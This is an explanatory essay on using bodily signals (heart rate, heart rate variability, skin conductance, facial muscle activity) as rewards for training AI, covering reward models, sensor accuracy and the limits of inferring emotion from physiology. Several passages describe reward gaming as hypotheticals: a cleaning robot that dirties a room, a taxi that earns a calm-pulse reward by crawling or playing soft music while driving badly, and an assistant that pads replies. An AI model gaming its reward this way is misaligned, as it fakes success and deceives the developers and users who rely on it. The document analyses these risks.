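# Can Physiological Arousal Signals Serve as a Trustworthy Reward for Training AI?

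## From a bodily reaction to a training signal

A physiological reward signal is a recording of a person's bodily reactions, such as changes in heartbeat, sweating or facial muscle tension, that a developer turns into feedback for training an AI system. Developers usually get feedback from deliberate judgments, in which a person reads two answers, or watches two clips of a robot, and marks the better one. A bodily recording could replace or supplement those judgments. How reliably it can do so depends partly on machine learning and partly on an older question in psychology about how much a racing heart or a damp palm reveals about what someone feels.

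### Reward, policy and reward model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot controller or a chatbot) by trial and error. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, formally the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. The usual objective is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

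In chess, the rules supply the reward, but nobody can write down such a rule for most of what people want from an AI system, and a bad rule can reward the wrong behavior. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room to earn the reward for cleaning it again. Developers therefore often estimate the reward from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. The model first learns to imitate responses that people wrote. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores its outputs get from the reward model.

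One of their examples shows what a comparison looks like. A user asked who the South African president was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa, and the record of that choice is a preference label. To learn from it, the reward model gives each output a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

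This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. If A leads by one point, the loss for that pair is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so the reward has no natural zero, and a score of 3 has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

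The same formula works for agents that move through an environment. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the model adds up the rewards for all the steps in each clip and compares the totals. The model must therefore infer which moments made one clip better.

Deliberate labels have well-known faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their culture, and notes that a labeller may favour a confident answer that is wrong. Adding more labellers does not remove the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled and combined the opinions, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy, not a measuring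 device. Since ratings are imperfect, it would be unfair to require bodily signals to be perfect.

### The nerves behind the signal

Most of these signals originate in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and gut, mostly without deliberate control. Facial muscles are an exception, since people can also move them at will. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, divides the autonomic system into sympathetic, parasympathetic and enteric parts. The enteric part manages digestion and plays little role here. Sympathetic activity prepares the body for exertion or danger by making the heart beat faster and harder, raising blood pressure and slowing digestion. Parasympathetic activity, much of it carried by the vagus nerve, slows the heart and supports digestion. Sympathetic fibres also supply the sweat glands and the blood vessels of the skin,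 which have almost no parasympathetic supply.

Two features of this system make sensor readings hard to interpret. The sympathetic branch is active even when nothing stressful is happening, because it maintains the tone of the blood vessels, so a sensor detects changes from a moving baseline. The two branches also do not always change in opposite directions. *Autonomic determinism*, a 1991 article in *Psychological Review*, argued that autonomic states vary across a two-dimensional space rather than along one line from parasympathetic to sympathetic dominance. A faster heartbeat can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both.

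### Arousal, valence, emotion, preference, welfare

A developer who wants to train on bodily signals has to decide what they are signals of. Five candidates are easy to run together.

Arousal is how activated a person is. Someone who has just sprinted for a bus shows high bodily arousal, with a pounding heart, sweat and fast breathing. Felt arousal is the matching experience. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) describes it as a scale running from sleep through drowsiness and alertness to frenetic excitement.

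Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Someone dozing in a warm bath and someone listless with gloom may be equally low in arousal but opposite in valence. The same is true at high arousal, where *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* places elation beside anger. Russell calls the blend of valence and arousal at a given moment "core affect" and adds that people have no direct access to what causes it. Someone who feels tense after a hard week at work may blame whatever is in front of them. This matters for training because a sensor on the person's finger cannot identify the cause either.

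A discrete emotion is a named category such as fear, anger or joy. One category can include many different behaviors. Russell's invented character Alice freezes when she is afraid of falling, squashes a spider that frightens her, speeds to the airport when she fears missing her plane, and phones the doctor when she fears that her child is ill. Psychologists dispute whether instances of the same emotion share a bodily pattern that other emotions lack.

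The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, which sets it apart from simply liking something or feeling good. Alice, for example, was frightened when she first saw the film *Aliens*, but she enjoyed it and would pay to see it again. A system that scored a fast heart rate as bad would steer her away from films she wants to watch.

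Welfare is how well things go for a person. A painful visit to the dentist may still leave the patient better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts philosophers' competing theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. Desire theorists hold that getting what one wants counts, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. If hedonism is right, a sensor that measured valence perfectly over a whole lifetime would measure welfare. On the other two accounts it would miss something, because it would give the same reading for a real friendship and an equally pleasant illusion of one.

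People can also prefer things that do not benefit them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is free and always available, gives no pleasure, and creates a strong craving every morning. Taking it satisfies a desire each day, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone would have to start. So a preference label, which records that a person favours one output, differs from a harm label, which records that an output or event was bad for the person, and a bodily reading might support one, both or neither.

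### Why designers want bodily signals

Poole and Lee sort feedback by how a person gives it. Explicit feedback is deliberate, like pressing a button. Implicit feedback comes through social cues such as facial expression or tone of voice. Intrinsic feedback, as they call it, comes from biological signals. They list heart rate and blood pressure among these signals, but their review concentrates on the brain.

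Physiological signals are appealing partly because they can provide frequent feedback. Ratings are slow to collect, and Poole and Lee report that a well-known system for learning from comparisons needed around 5,500 of them for Atari games. A pulse sensor produces data for as long as someone wears it, and the wearer doesn't have to stop and think. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses light to measure blood flow in the brain, and cites as an advantage that people can give feedback without speaking or moving. Poole and Lee also suggest that someone could perform a task while their own reactions label each move as good or bad, which would be nearly impossible with a button. They considered it unresolved whether automatic feedback arrives faster and more consistently than deliberate feedback.

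Bodily reactions can also come before the event that a designer wants to prevent. A crash gives a learning system a single large penalty, which comes too late and gives little indication of which earlier action caused the crash. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded people's pulses during simulated driving to train a driving agent. In one recording, the pulse wave in the driver's finger began to shrink before the car hit a wall, as the body drew blood away from the extremities. McDuff and Kapoor point out that such a reaction can occur without a crash, which makes near misses usable as training data.

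Finally, the signals seem hard to fake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar argument for using error-related potentials, which are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices a mistake. It notes that they arise automatically and involuntarily. A rater who wants to please an employer or finish early has less control over such a response than over which button to press. But this removes only one source of error, because an involuntary response such as a shiver may have nothing to do with the quality of a chatbot's answer.

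### From state to behaviour

Suppose that a passenger in a driverless taxi wears a pulse sensor, and that the company wants the taxi to learn from it. Seven stages separate the passenger's experience from the way the car later drives:

1. State: the car passes very close to a cyclist and the passenger is afraid.
2. Bodily change: sympathetic nerves speed up the heart and narrow the small vessels in the fingers.
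3. Sensor reading: an optical sensor on one finger records smaller pulse waves.
4. Inferred state: software classifies those seconds as "stressed".
5. Label: the company's database marks the close pass as worse than a wider one.
6. Learned reward: a model trained on many such labels gives low scores to close passes.
7. Behaviour: a policy trained on those scores leaves cyclists more room.

The sequence can go wrong at any step. The passenger may have reacted to a text message rather than the cyclist. Cold may have narrowed the blood vessels in the passenger's hands, or the sensor may have slipped. The software may have detected stress correctly, but the label may have linked it to the wrong manoeuvre. Good driving at the end does not show that the earlier steps worked, because a model can learn to keep its distance by using the size of objects on the screen, without learning anything about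 fear.

Some systems skip the stage of naming an emotion. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave directly from the driver's view of the road, and they sensibly present the prediction only as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. But anyone who uses such a prediction as a reward has to decide whether a smaller pulse wave is good or bad, which reintroduces the inference about the person's state.

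### Three ways to use a reading

The most direct approach is to send the reading, or a simple decoding of it, to the agent as a reward while the person watches. Poole and Lee describe an early experiment that did this with brain signals. An agent searched for a goal, and whenever a move triggered an error response in the observer's brain, the agent became less likely to repeat it. The method is quick, but a missing error response is hard to interpret, because the designer can count the move as correct or as unrated. Low bodily arousal is at least as ambiguous, since a calm passenger may approve of the driving or may be asleep.

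Readings can instead supply labels for a reward model. The developer records people's reactions to many outputs, converts them into preference or harm labels, and trains a model that later works with no person present. The developer therefore has time to discard bad recordings and compare the labels with what people say. But a consistent mistake in the labels becomes part of the reward, and the model applies it to cases where no one's bodily reaction was ever recorded.

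In the remaining design, a bodily term acts as a harm cost beside an ordinary task reward. McDuff and Kapoor use the weighted sum

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × bodily term,

where the bodily term is high when the model predicts a calm driver. With λ at 1 the agent ignores the body; with λ at 0 it has no task. This asks less of the signal, because the task reward still states what the agent is for and the bodily term only has to flag trouble. The price is that somebody has to choose λ, and so has to decide how much progress is worth how much predicted stress. No measurement of the pulse can settle that.

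### What "trustworthy" means

A bodily signal is trustworthy as a reward if it meets three conditions. First, it must track what the designer intends it to measure, so that a signal meant to show harm rises with harm and not just with effort or excitement. Second, it must do so across people and settings, including people whose data the developer never collected and settings less controlled than a laboratory. Third, it must still do so after an agent has been trained to raise it.

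A reward signal does not have to be clean to be useful for training. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), decoded error responses from nearly all of the twelve people recorded sped up learning, even where the decoder was only moderately accurate. Poole and Lee report similar tolerance in earlier work. Random errors tend to cancel over many trials, but with consistently biased errors, more data only makes the system learn the bias more firmly. A sensor that misreads one moment in five at random may therefore be a better basis for training than one that detects arousal almost perfectly when the designer wanted to detect harm.

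The condition about training is the hardest to check in advance. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit weaknesses in its reward model without getting better at what people wanted. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which limits the exploitation but doesn't correct the faulty reward. Bodily signals add a difficulty because the agent may be able to act on the body directly. A taxi rewarded for a passenger's calm pulse can earn that reward by driving well, by crawling along at walking pace, or by playing soft music while it drives badly. Calm and good driving might be closely correlated in recordings from ordinary taxi rides, but that correlation might not hold for a car that had learned to produce calm by other means.

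## What heart, sweat and muscle sensors record

Electrodes on the chest measure the heart's voltage, those on the hand measure changes in how well damp skin conducts electricity, and those on the face detect muscle contractions. No sensor that a developer could attach to a user measures emotion directly. Psychophysiology, the study of how bodily events relate to mental ones, has separate rules for each kind of recording, and the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *Guidelines Papers* list them under separate headings.

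The signals are not interchangeable. Cacioppo, Tassinary and Berntson write in *Strong Inference in Psychophysiological Science* that for most of the twentieth century researchers chose among them largely by preference, because they assumed that all of them reflected arousal. Those researchers already knew that the measures correlated only weakly with one another. A developer who replaces a sweat sensor with a more comfortable pulse sensor therefore changes what the system measures.

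### The heartbeat

The heart can beat without instructions from the brain. Cells in the sinoatrial node, in its right upper chamber, fire rhythmically by themselves, and nerves speed them up or slow them down. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that each beat produces at the skin. Its tallest spike, the R wave, appears as the main pumping chambers receive the signal to contract. Software measures the interval from one R wave to the next, and heart rate follows by division:

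beats per minute = 60,000 / interval in milliseconds.

An interval of 800 ms between heartbeats gives a rate of 75 beats per minute. Converting intervals to rates distorts comparisons, because shortening the interval by 100 ms adds about 7 beats per minute at a starting rate of 60, but 20 at a starting rate of 100. In the Society's updated guidelines, *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024) often prefer the interval for questions about how nerves control the heart, because it lengthens almost in proportion to the firing of the vagus nerve.

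Both autonomic branches act on the sinoatrial node at once. Quigley and colleagues break the resting interval into parts:

interval = intrinsic interval − sympathetic shortening + parasympathetic lengthening + interaction + error.

The intrinsic interval is the time there would be between heartbeats if no nerves reached the heart. One estimate for a typical 40-year-old is an intrinsic interval of 600 ms, with 35 ms of sympathetic shortening, 280 ms of parasympathetic lengthening and no noticeable interaction between the two. This gives an actual interval of 845 ms, or 71 beats per minute. Someone with the same intrinsic interval but 135 ms of shortening and 380 ms of lengthening would have the same heart rate, even though both effects were stronger.

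Changes in heart rate are just as ambiguous. The guidelines include data from ten people who did a reaction-time task, mental arithmetic and a speech. Similar changes in heart rate came from quite different combinations of sympathetic and parasympathetic change. Researchers can separate the two with drugs that block one branch, but this is hardly practical outside a laboratory.

The branches also differ in speed. Parasympathetic activity changes the current or next interval between heartbeats. Sympathetic activity takes about 1.7 seconds to affect the heart, which responds only to slow changes in sympathetic nerve firing. A quick change in heart rate is therefore probably parasympathetic.

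Many things besides emotion affect the heart. Standing up lowers parasympathetic firing and raises sympathetic firing. Walking, talking and falling asleep all have large effects, and caffeine may too. In recordings from daily life, researchers can log posture and movement and compare only moments when these match. They can also predict the heart rate that movement alone would cause and subtract it from the observed rate, which leaves what they call "additional" heart rate. A taxi company could do this with a cheap motion sensor, but the result would still include the effects of a coffee or a phone call.

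### Variation between beats

Even at rest, the intervals between beats are uneven, and heart rate variability (HRV) is the general name for measures of that unevenness. One of the simplest is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. For N intervals I₁ to I_N,

RMSSD = √[ Σ (Iₖ₊₁ − Iₖ)² / (N − 1) ].

Suppose five intervals last 800, 840, 790, 830 and 810 ms. The differences between successive intervals are +40, −50, +40 and −20 ms. Their squares add up to 6,100 and average 1,525, and the square root of that average is about 39 ms.

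Now suppose the software misses the beat between the second and third intervals. It records a single interval of 1,630 ms, and the RMSSD rises to about 666 ms. If an automatic repair then splits the long interval into equal halves, the average heart rate is correct, but the RMSSD falls to about 15 ms. One mistake has less effect in a longer recording, but Quigley and colleagues warn that a single missed beat in two minutes can still inflate HRV several-fold.

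A second measure, high-frequency power, isolates the variation that goes with breathing. Software converts the intervals between heartbeats into an evenly spaced series, splits it into waves of different frequencies, and adds up the power between 0.12 and 0.40 Hz, or 7.2 to 24 breaths a minute. If a person breathes 15 times a minute and the interval swings smoothly by 40 ms on either side of its average, the power is 40²/2, or 800 ms².

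The heart speeds up and slows down with each breath because the brainstem restrains parasympathetic activity while a person breathes in and releases it while they breathe out. Sympathetic nerves also carry the breathing rhythm, but the sinoatrial node responds to them too slowly for that rhythm to show up in heart rate. High-frequency power is therefore a reasonable index of parasympathetic influence on the heart, as long as breathing stays about the same.

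Breathing often changes, and slower or deeper breaths enlarge the swing in heart rate even when average parasympathetic activity is constant. If breathing slows to six breaths a minute, the swing leaves the high-frequency band, and measured power in that band can collapse even as the swing grows. Relaxation exercises can easily slow breathing this much. One popular technique, inhaling for four seconds, holding for seven and exhaling for eight, makes about three breaths a minute. Speech also disrupts the breathing rhythm, and silently mouthing words during a hard task can too. HRV from someone talking to a voice assistant is therefore not comparable with HRV from someone listening to it.

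RMSSD seems less sensitive to breathing than high-frequency power is. In a study of twelve healthy volunteers, going from 15 to 24 breaths a minute lowered high-frequency power but did not significantly change RMSSD. Quigley and colleagues do not consider this an advantage, since RMSSD is steadier partly because it mixes in variation from other sources. They also describe a ceiling effect, in which the swing in heart rate can nearly vanish at very high levels of parasympathetic activity, such as in deep sleep. A developer who treated high HRV as a sign of welfare would then score some of the most rested people as badly off.

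HRV also takes time to measure. High-frequency power requires about 30 seconds to a minute of recording. RMSSD can use recordings as short as ten seconds, but the evidence for such short recordings comes from averaging several of them while people rested.

### The dispute over the frequency ratio

Many stress studies report the ratio of low-frequency power (about 0.05 to 0.15 Hz) to high-frequency power of heart rate variability (HRV). The physiologist Alberto Malliani and coworkers proposed that this ratio measures the balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity, with a high ratio meaning sympathetic dominance. They had some evidence from tilt-table tests. Tilting a person upright raises sympathetic activity and lowers parasympathetic activity, and the low-frequency share of HRV rises with the angle, although the correlation seldom exceeds 0.7.

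Other experiments contradict the proposal. Exercise activates the sympathetic nerves of the heart, yet low-frequency power fell when people exercised. A full dose of atropine, which blocks parasympathetic effects, abolishes the low-frequency rhythm, so the rhythm can't be purely sympathetic. The rhythm also persists in people with tetraplegia whose injury has cut the sympathetic pathways from the brainstem but spared the vagus nerve. Much of it seems to come from the baroreflex, which adjusts the heart to counter rises and falls in blood pressure that recur about every ten seconds.

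The ratio also wrongly assumes that one branch always falls when the other rises. Quigley and colleagues conclude that its use as an index of autonomic balance is "no longer tenable". Carter, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for rigor and reproducibility of heart rate variability*, also reject HRV as a specific marker of sympathetic activity or of balance. When a user relaxes and their breathing slows to six breaths a minute, the breathing rhythm moves from the high band to the low one, which raises the ratio. A reward that treated a higher ratio as stress would penalise whatever had calmed them.

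### The optical pulse

Wristbands usually replace the ECG with photoplethysmography. A small lamp shines light into the skin, and a detector measures how much returns as each heartbeat pushes blood through the tissue. The time between pulse peaks approximates the time between heartbeats. McDuff and Kapoor's driving system learned to predict the height of the pulse wave.

Software cannot time the optical pulse as precisely as the R wave, because the pulse is a rounded hump and the R wave is a sharp spike. The arteries also reshape the pulse on its way from the heart, so two identical intervals on an ECG can become unequal at the wrist. Movement and cold disturb the signal too. In the chilly room of a brain scanner, the pulse from a finger can fade until someone puts a blanket over the hand. Many wearables use green light, which skin colour affects more than it affects infrared light. The size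 of the effect depends on the device and the wearer's activity, but it could leave a company with noisier labels from darker-skinned users.

According to Quigley and colleagues, beat-to-beat intervals from optical sensors agree acceptably or well with ECG intervals at rest, but typically less well during activity. They describe the agreement for heart rate variability as only modest and recommend an ECG unless practical constraints rule it out. Wristbands are much more reliable for measuring average heart rate over several minutes.

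### Sweat

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical properties as sweat glands fill and empty. A device applies a small constant voltage between two electrodes, measures the current, and divides it by the voltage to get the skin's conductance. For example, a current of 2.5 microamperes at 0.5 volts gives a conductance of 5 microsiemens. Only sympathetic nerves drive these glands, so EDA avoids the ambiguity of heart rate, which both sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves affect.

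An electrodermal recording has a slowly drifting level with brief responses on top. In *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026) associate the level with sustained arousal and the brief responses with reactions to particular stimuli, and they note that these responses depend on how new, intense or significant the stimulus is. A chatbot's answer could produce such a response whether it was surprisingly good or surprisingly rude.

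A skin conductance response begins one to several seconds after its cause and takes seconds longer to peak and fade. Researchers set the usual timing rules more than forty years ago, from recordings on paper. *Latency of skin conductance responses across stimulus modalities* (Sjouwerman and Lonsdorf, 2019) tested these rules by digitally recording responses to touches, sounds and images. It largely confirmed them, although the best time window may be narrower than the traditional one and may depend on the sense involved.

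When events come quickly, a second response starts before the first has faded. One remedy treats the recording as a sum:

conductance(t) = level(t) + Σ aₖ h(t − tₖ),

where tₖ is the time of the k-th burst of nerve activity, aₖ is its size, and h is the shape of a single response. Software then searches for the bursts that best reproduce the recording. This works well if the software has the right shape for h, but the shape varies, in part because the pores of the sweat glands sometimes open during a response.

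Some people hardly respond at all, even to a loud sound. A flat trace from such a person is not evidence of calm, and rescaling it to match everyone else's would mostly amplify measurement noise. A developer can test for this by playing a sudden sound at the start of a session and checking for a response.

Sweat also cools the body, so researchers who study the climate inside buildings use EDA too. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, a review, found 30 studies that measured it, half of them with the Empatica E4, a wristband that stress researchers also use widely. People often start sweating before they consciously feel too hot. If a poorly ventilated office gets hot in the afternoon, an assistant that learns from EDA there might pick up preferences about whatever people happen to ask it at that time.

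Palms and fingers are the best places to record sweat because they have the most sweat glands, but sensors there get in the way of typing. For this reason, *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues, 2025) tested the chest, back and forehead on 25 people. Wrist sensors also leave the hands free, but they pick up weaker signals and more sweating from heat.

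### Facial muscles

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscle fibres as motor nerves make them contract. These nerves belong to the somatic system, which controls voluntary movement, so facial EMG is not an autonomic measure. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) left facial EMG out of their meta-analysis of autonomic changes during emotion and planned to treat it separately.

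The two most important sites for muscle sensors are on the face. The corrugator muscle, above the inner end of the eyebrow, draws the brows together in a frown. The zygomaticus muscle, which runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth, pulls that corner up in a smile. Researchers use activity in these muscles as evidence of valence, which heart and sweat recordings capture poorly.

The raw voltage from a muscle sensor swings above and below zero, so a plain average nearly cancels out. Software usually filters the signal and then computes its typical size over a short window, for example as a root mean square. Readings of 3, −4, 5 and −2 microvolts have a plain average of 0.5 but a root mean square of about 3.7. The developer then compares this number with the same person's resting value, because electrode placement and skin contact also affect it.

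Facial EMG is the fastest of these signals and can change well within a second of a cause. It can also detect contractions too weak for an onlooker to notice. But speaking and chewing activate the muscles around the mouth, and electrodes over the zygomaticus also pick up activity from neighbouring muscles. People frown at small print and in bright light, and many frown when they concentrate. They also smile out of politeness, so facial EMG is easier to fake than a sweat response.

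### How well wearables agree with research equipment

Peeters and colleagues tested the EmbracePlus, the successor to the Empatica E4, against the Shimmer3, a research-grade recorder with gelled electrodes. Fifty-three volunteers wore both on the same wrist, with the electrodes about a centimetre apart. They did breathing exercises, then a Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour), and then walked along a plank that appeared, in virtual reality, to be 80 storeys above a city.

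The two signals correlated at only 0.30 on average, which means that one accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand how large a difference they would accept, and the share of comparisons within those limits was small:

| EDA measure | Differences within acceptable limits |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | 44% |
| Summed size of responses per minute | 24% |
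| Number of responses per minute | 5% |

Both devices registered increases on all four of the study's EDA measures during the plank task. On the Stroop task, the Shimmer3 did so again, but the EmbracePlus registered increases on only two and missed the rise in the number and summed size of responses. The plank task makes detection easier because people were walking as well as frightened. A chatbot's reply will rarely be as stressful as either task.

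The comparison device was also worn on the wrist rather than the fingers, so these figures do not show how far the wristband falls short of the best laboratory practice. The researchers discarded recordings from twelve people, almost a quarter of the participants, because of poor signal quality, even though the sessions took place in a quiet, temperature-controlled room with two researchers present. The Shimmer3 was at fault in seven of those cases.

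*Selecting optimal wearables for measuring physiological arousal in robot-delivered mindfulness-based exercises* found even weaker agreement between a Shimmer sensor built into a sock and an Empatica E4 on the wrist. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.027. The two devices' averages did not differ significantly at baseline, so similar group averages can hide almost complete disagreement between individual readings. Feet and wrists may sweat differently, and the correlation cannot separate that difference from device error.

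Changes within a session seem more reliable than absolute values. In *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, a Shimmer3 on the fingers gave consistently higher EDA readings than an E4 on the wrist, but the two showed similar patterns across tasks. Both recorded higher EDA during physical activity than during any mental or emotional task. The analysis found no significant difference between the devices' patterns, but this does not show that the patterns were the same.

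A developer should therefore compare each person with their own earlier readings on the same device. Replacing the device can make old and new readings incomparable. Empatica discontinued the E4 in 2025, and Peeters and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which the EmbracePlus gave lower absolute values than the E4. If a company switched from the E4 to the EmbracePlus and kept its old threshold for "stressed", its users would appear to have become calmer, and the company would wrongly credit the latest version of its assistant.

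### Matching a response to its cause

Suppose that a chatbot's reply is made up of twenty-word sentences and that the user reads four words a second, so each sentence takes five seconds. At second 23, a skin conductance response begins. If the delay between cause and response is equally likely to be anything from one to four seconds, the cause fell between seconds 19 and 22. The user was reading the fourth sentence until second 20 and the fifth after that, so the fourth should get a third of the credit or blame and the fifth two-thirds. But if the user takes 10% longer over each sentence than the developer assumed, the fourth sentence lasts from second 16.5 to second 22 and should get all the credit or blame.

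In real reading, people skip ahead and go back, and a sentence may upset them only once a later one makes its meaning clear. Averaging over many readers does not help if the software consistently assumes too short a delay before the body reacts, because it then attributes the reaction to whatever text tends to come next. If an assistant often apologises right after a blunder, the reward model could learn that apologies are upsetting.

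Facial EMG is fast enough to show a reaction to a single sentence. High-frequency HRV needs 30 seconds to a minute of recording, which covers at least six of the reply's ten sentences, so it could at best score the reply as a whole.

The developer could show one sentence at a time, with pauses long enough for each response to fade. But this makes the assistant tedious to use and can create an artefact. Quigley and colleagues warn that events repeating at a frequency within the HRV band can impose their own rhythm on the heart. A new sentence every five seconds is a frequency of 0.2 Hz, in the middle of the breathing band. Eye tracking is less intrusive and would show which words the user was looking at, if the eye tracker's and body sensor's clocks agree closely. Peeters and colleagues marked events to the nearest second, which was enough for tasks lasting minutes but would be too coarse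 for sentences.

A developer can also score the whole reply, as an ordinary preference label does, instead of scoring each sentence. This loses much of the frequent feedback that made bodily signals attractive, and the developer must still decide how to account for length. If the developer treats skin conductance responses as signs of distress and counts the total, long replies score worse simply because they take longer to read. If the developer counts responses per minute, an assistant can lower the rate by adding several paragraphs of padding around an upsetting sentence.

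## How far a state can be inferred from a signal

A developer who has solved the timing problem knows which sentence made a user's palms sweat, but not whether it frightened, delighted or merely surprised them. Laboratory studies show that fear raises skin conductance, but a reward system has to make the reverse inference, from the signal to the state.

### Reasoning backwards

Even if fear always raises skin conductance, a rise in a user's skin conductance doesn't show that the user was afraid, because other states may raise it too. Concluding fear from the rise alone is a logical mistake called affirming the consequent. Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for a step from a bodily or brain signal back to a mental state. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a brain pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Seeing the pattern in someone else shows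 that they are anxious only if other states don't produce it too.

Skin conductance rises for many reasons. In 1930 the psychologist Carney Landis listed the causes researchers had found, and *Handbook of Psychophysiology* (Cacioppo, Tassinary and Berntson, 2000) reprints his list. It includes sounds, mental effort, tickling, pain, changes in breathing, college examinations and describing one's dreams. Forty of the investigators Landis counted took the response as a measure of emotion, ten said it need not be emotional, and twelve linked it to will or attention.

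A rise in skin conductance can still be evidence of fear, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence:

odds of fear after the signal = odds of fear before × P(signal | fear) / P(signal | no fear).

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1:4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a signal when a person is in a given state divided by its probability when they are not. Suppose the probability of fear is 20%, and a skin conductance response occurs in 80% of frightening moments and 40% of all other moments. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a response raises the odds of fear from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability from 20% to 33%. If responses also occurred in 80% of the other moments, the ratio would be 1, and a response would be no evidence of fear, even though fear usually produced one.

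Experiments on fear mostly estimate the top of that fraction, which depends on consistency (how regularly fear produces the signal). The bottom depends on specificity (how rarely other states produce it). It is harder to estimate because it averages over everything else that might be going on. It also changes with the setting, so a sweat response is better evidence of fear in someone reading a dull contract than in someone reading a joke.

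### Four relations between a state and a signal

In 1990, Cacioppo and Tassinary proposed classifying the links between psychological states and physiological signals by whether only one state produces the signal or several do, and by whether the link holds in one setting or in all settings.

| Relation | States that produce the signal | Where the link holds | What a reading permits |
|---|---|---|---|
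| Outcome | Several | One setting | Ruling a state out |
| Marker | One | One setting | Inferring the state in that setting |
| Concomitant | Several | All settings | Estimating how probable the state is |
| Invariant | One | All settings | Inferring the state anywhere |

A typical experiment establishes an outcome, such as that frightening films raised skin conductance in a particular laboratory. If fear reliably has this effect there and someone's skin conductance stays flat, the researcher can conclude that the person was probably not afraid, provided that their skin conductance does respond to some stimuli. An outcome can also decide between two theories that predict different readings. But it gives no logical ground for concluding that a person was afraid because their skin conductance rose.

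To establish a signal as a marker of a state, a researcher must show that the signal reliably predicts the state, that other states do not produce it, and under what conditions both are true. Researchers can interpret the marker only under those conditions, just as doctors can interpret a blood glucose test only if the patient has fasted. Cacioppo and colleagues accept that a slightly imperfect marker can still be useful.

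Pupil size once seemed to accompany liking, because people's pupils varied with their attitudes to pictures. Experiments with sounds and touch did not support this link. In several of the picture studies, people may have looked at darker parts of the pictures they liked, which would have widened their pupils anyway. Even when a signal does accompany a state, a researcher needs to know how often the signal occurs in ordinary life before inferring the state from it. Measuring the signal only when the experimenter induces the state makes the link look stronger than it is.

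A state can be inferred from a signal as surely as the signal can be inferred from the state only if their relationship is an invariant, meaning that it is one-to-one and holds in every context. Cacioppo and colleagues complain that researchers often assume invariants without establishing them.

A developer who collects labels in one controlled setting needs only a marker that works there, because the reward model can later run without sensors, but a company that puts wristbands on its customers needs a link between signal and state that holds wherever they go. Combining sensors may help in either case. Cacioppo and colleagues suggest treating a whole pattern of changes, including its course over time, as a single signal. Sweating and frowning together may fit fewer states than sweating alone. But a developer can multiply two signals' likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent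 given the state. Mental effort can cause both sweating and frowning, so multiplying their ratios could count the same evidence twice.

### Poldrack's test of reverse inference

The most influential critique of reverse inference concerns brain scans. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of it. One of his examples was a study in which rats had more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

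Poldrack estimated the strength of one such inference with BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose a spot in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that many researchers associate with language. The spot was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%), a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Activity there would therefore raise the probability of language processing from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only about 20%, depending on how likely it was beforehand.

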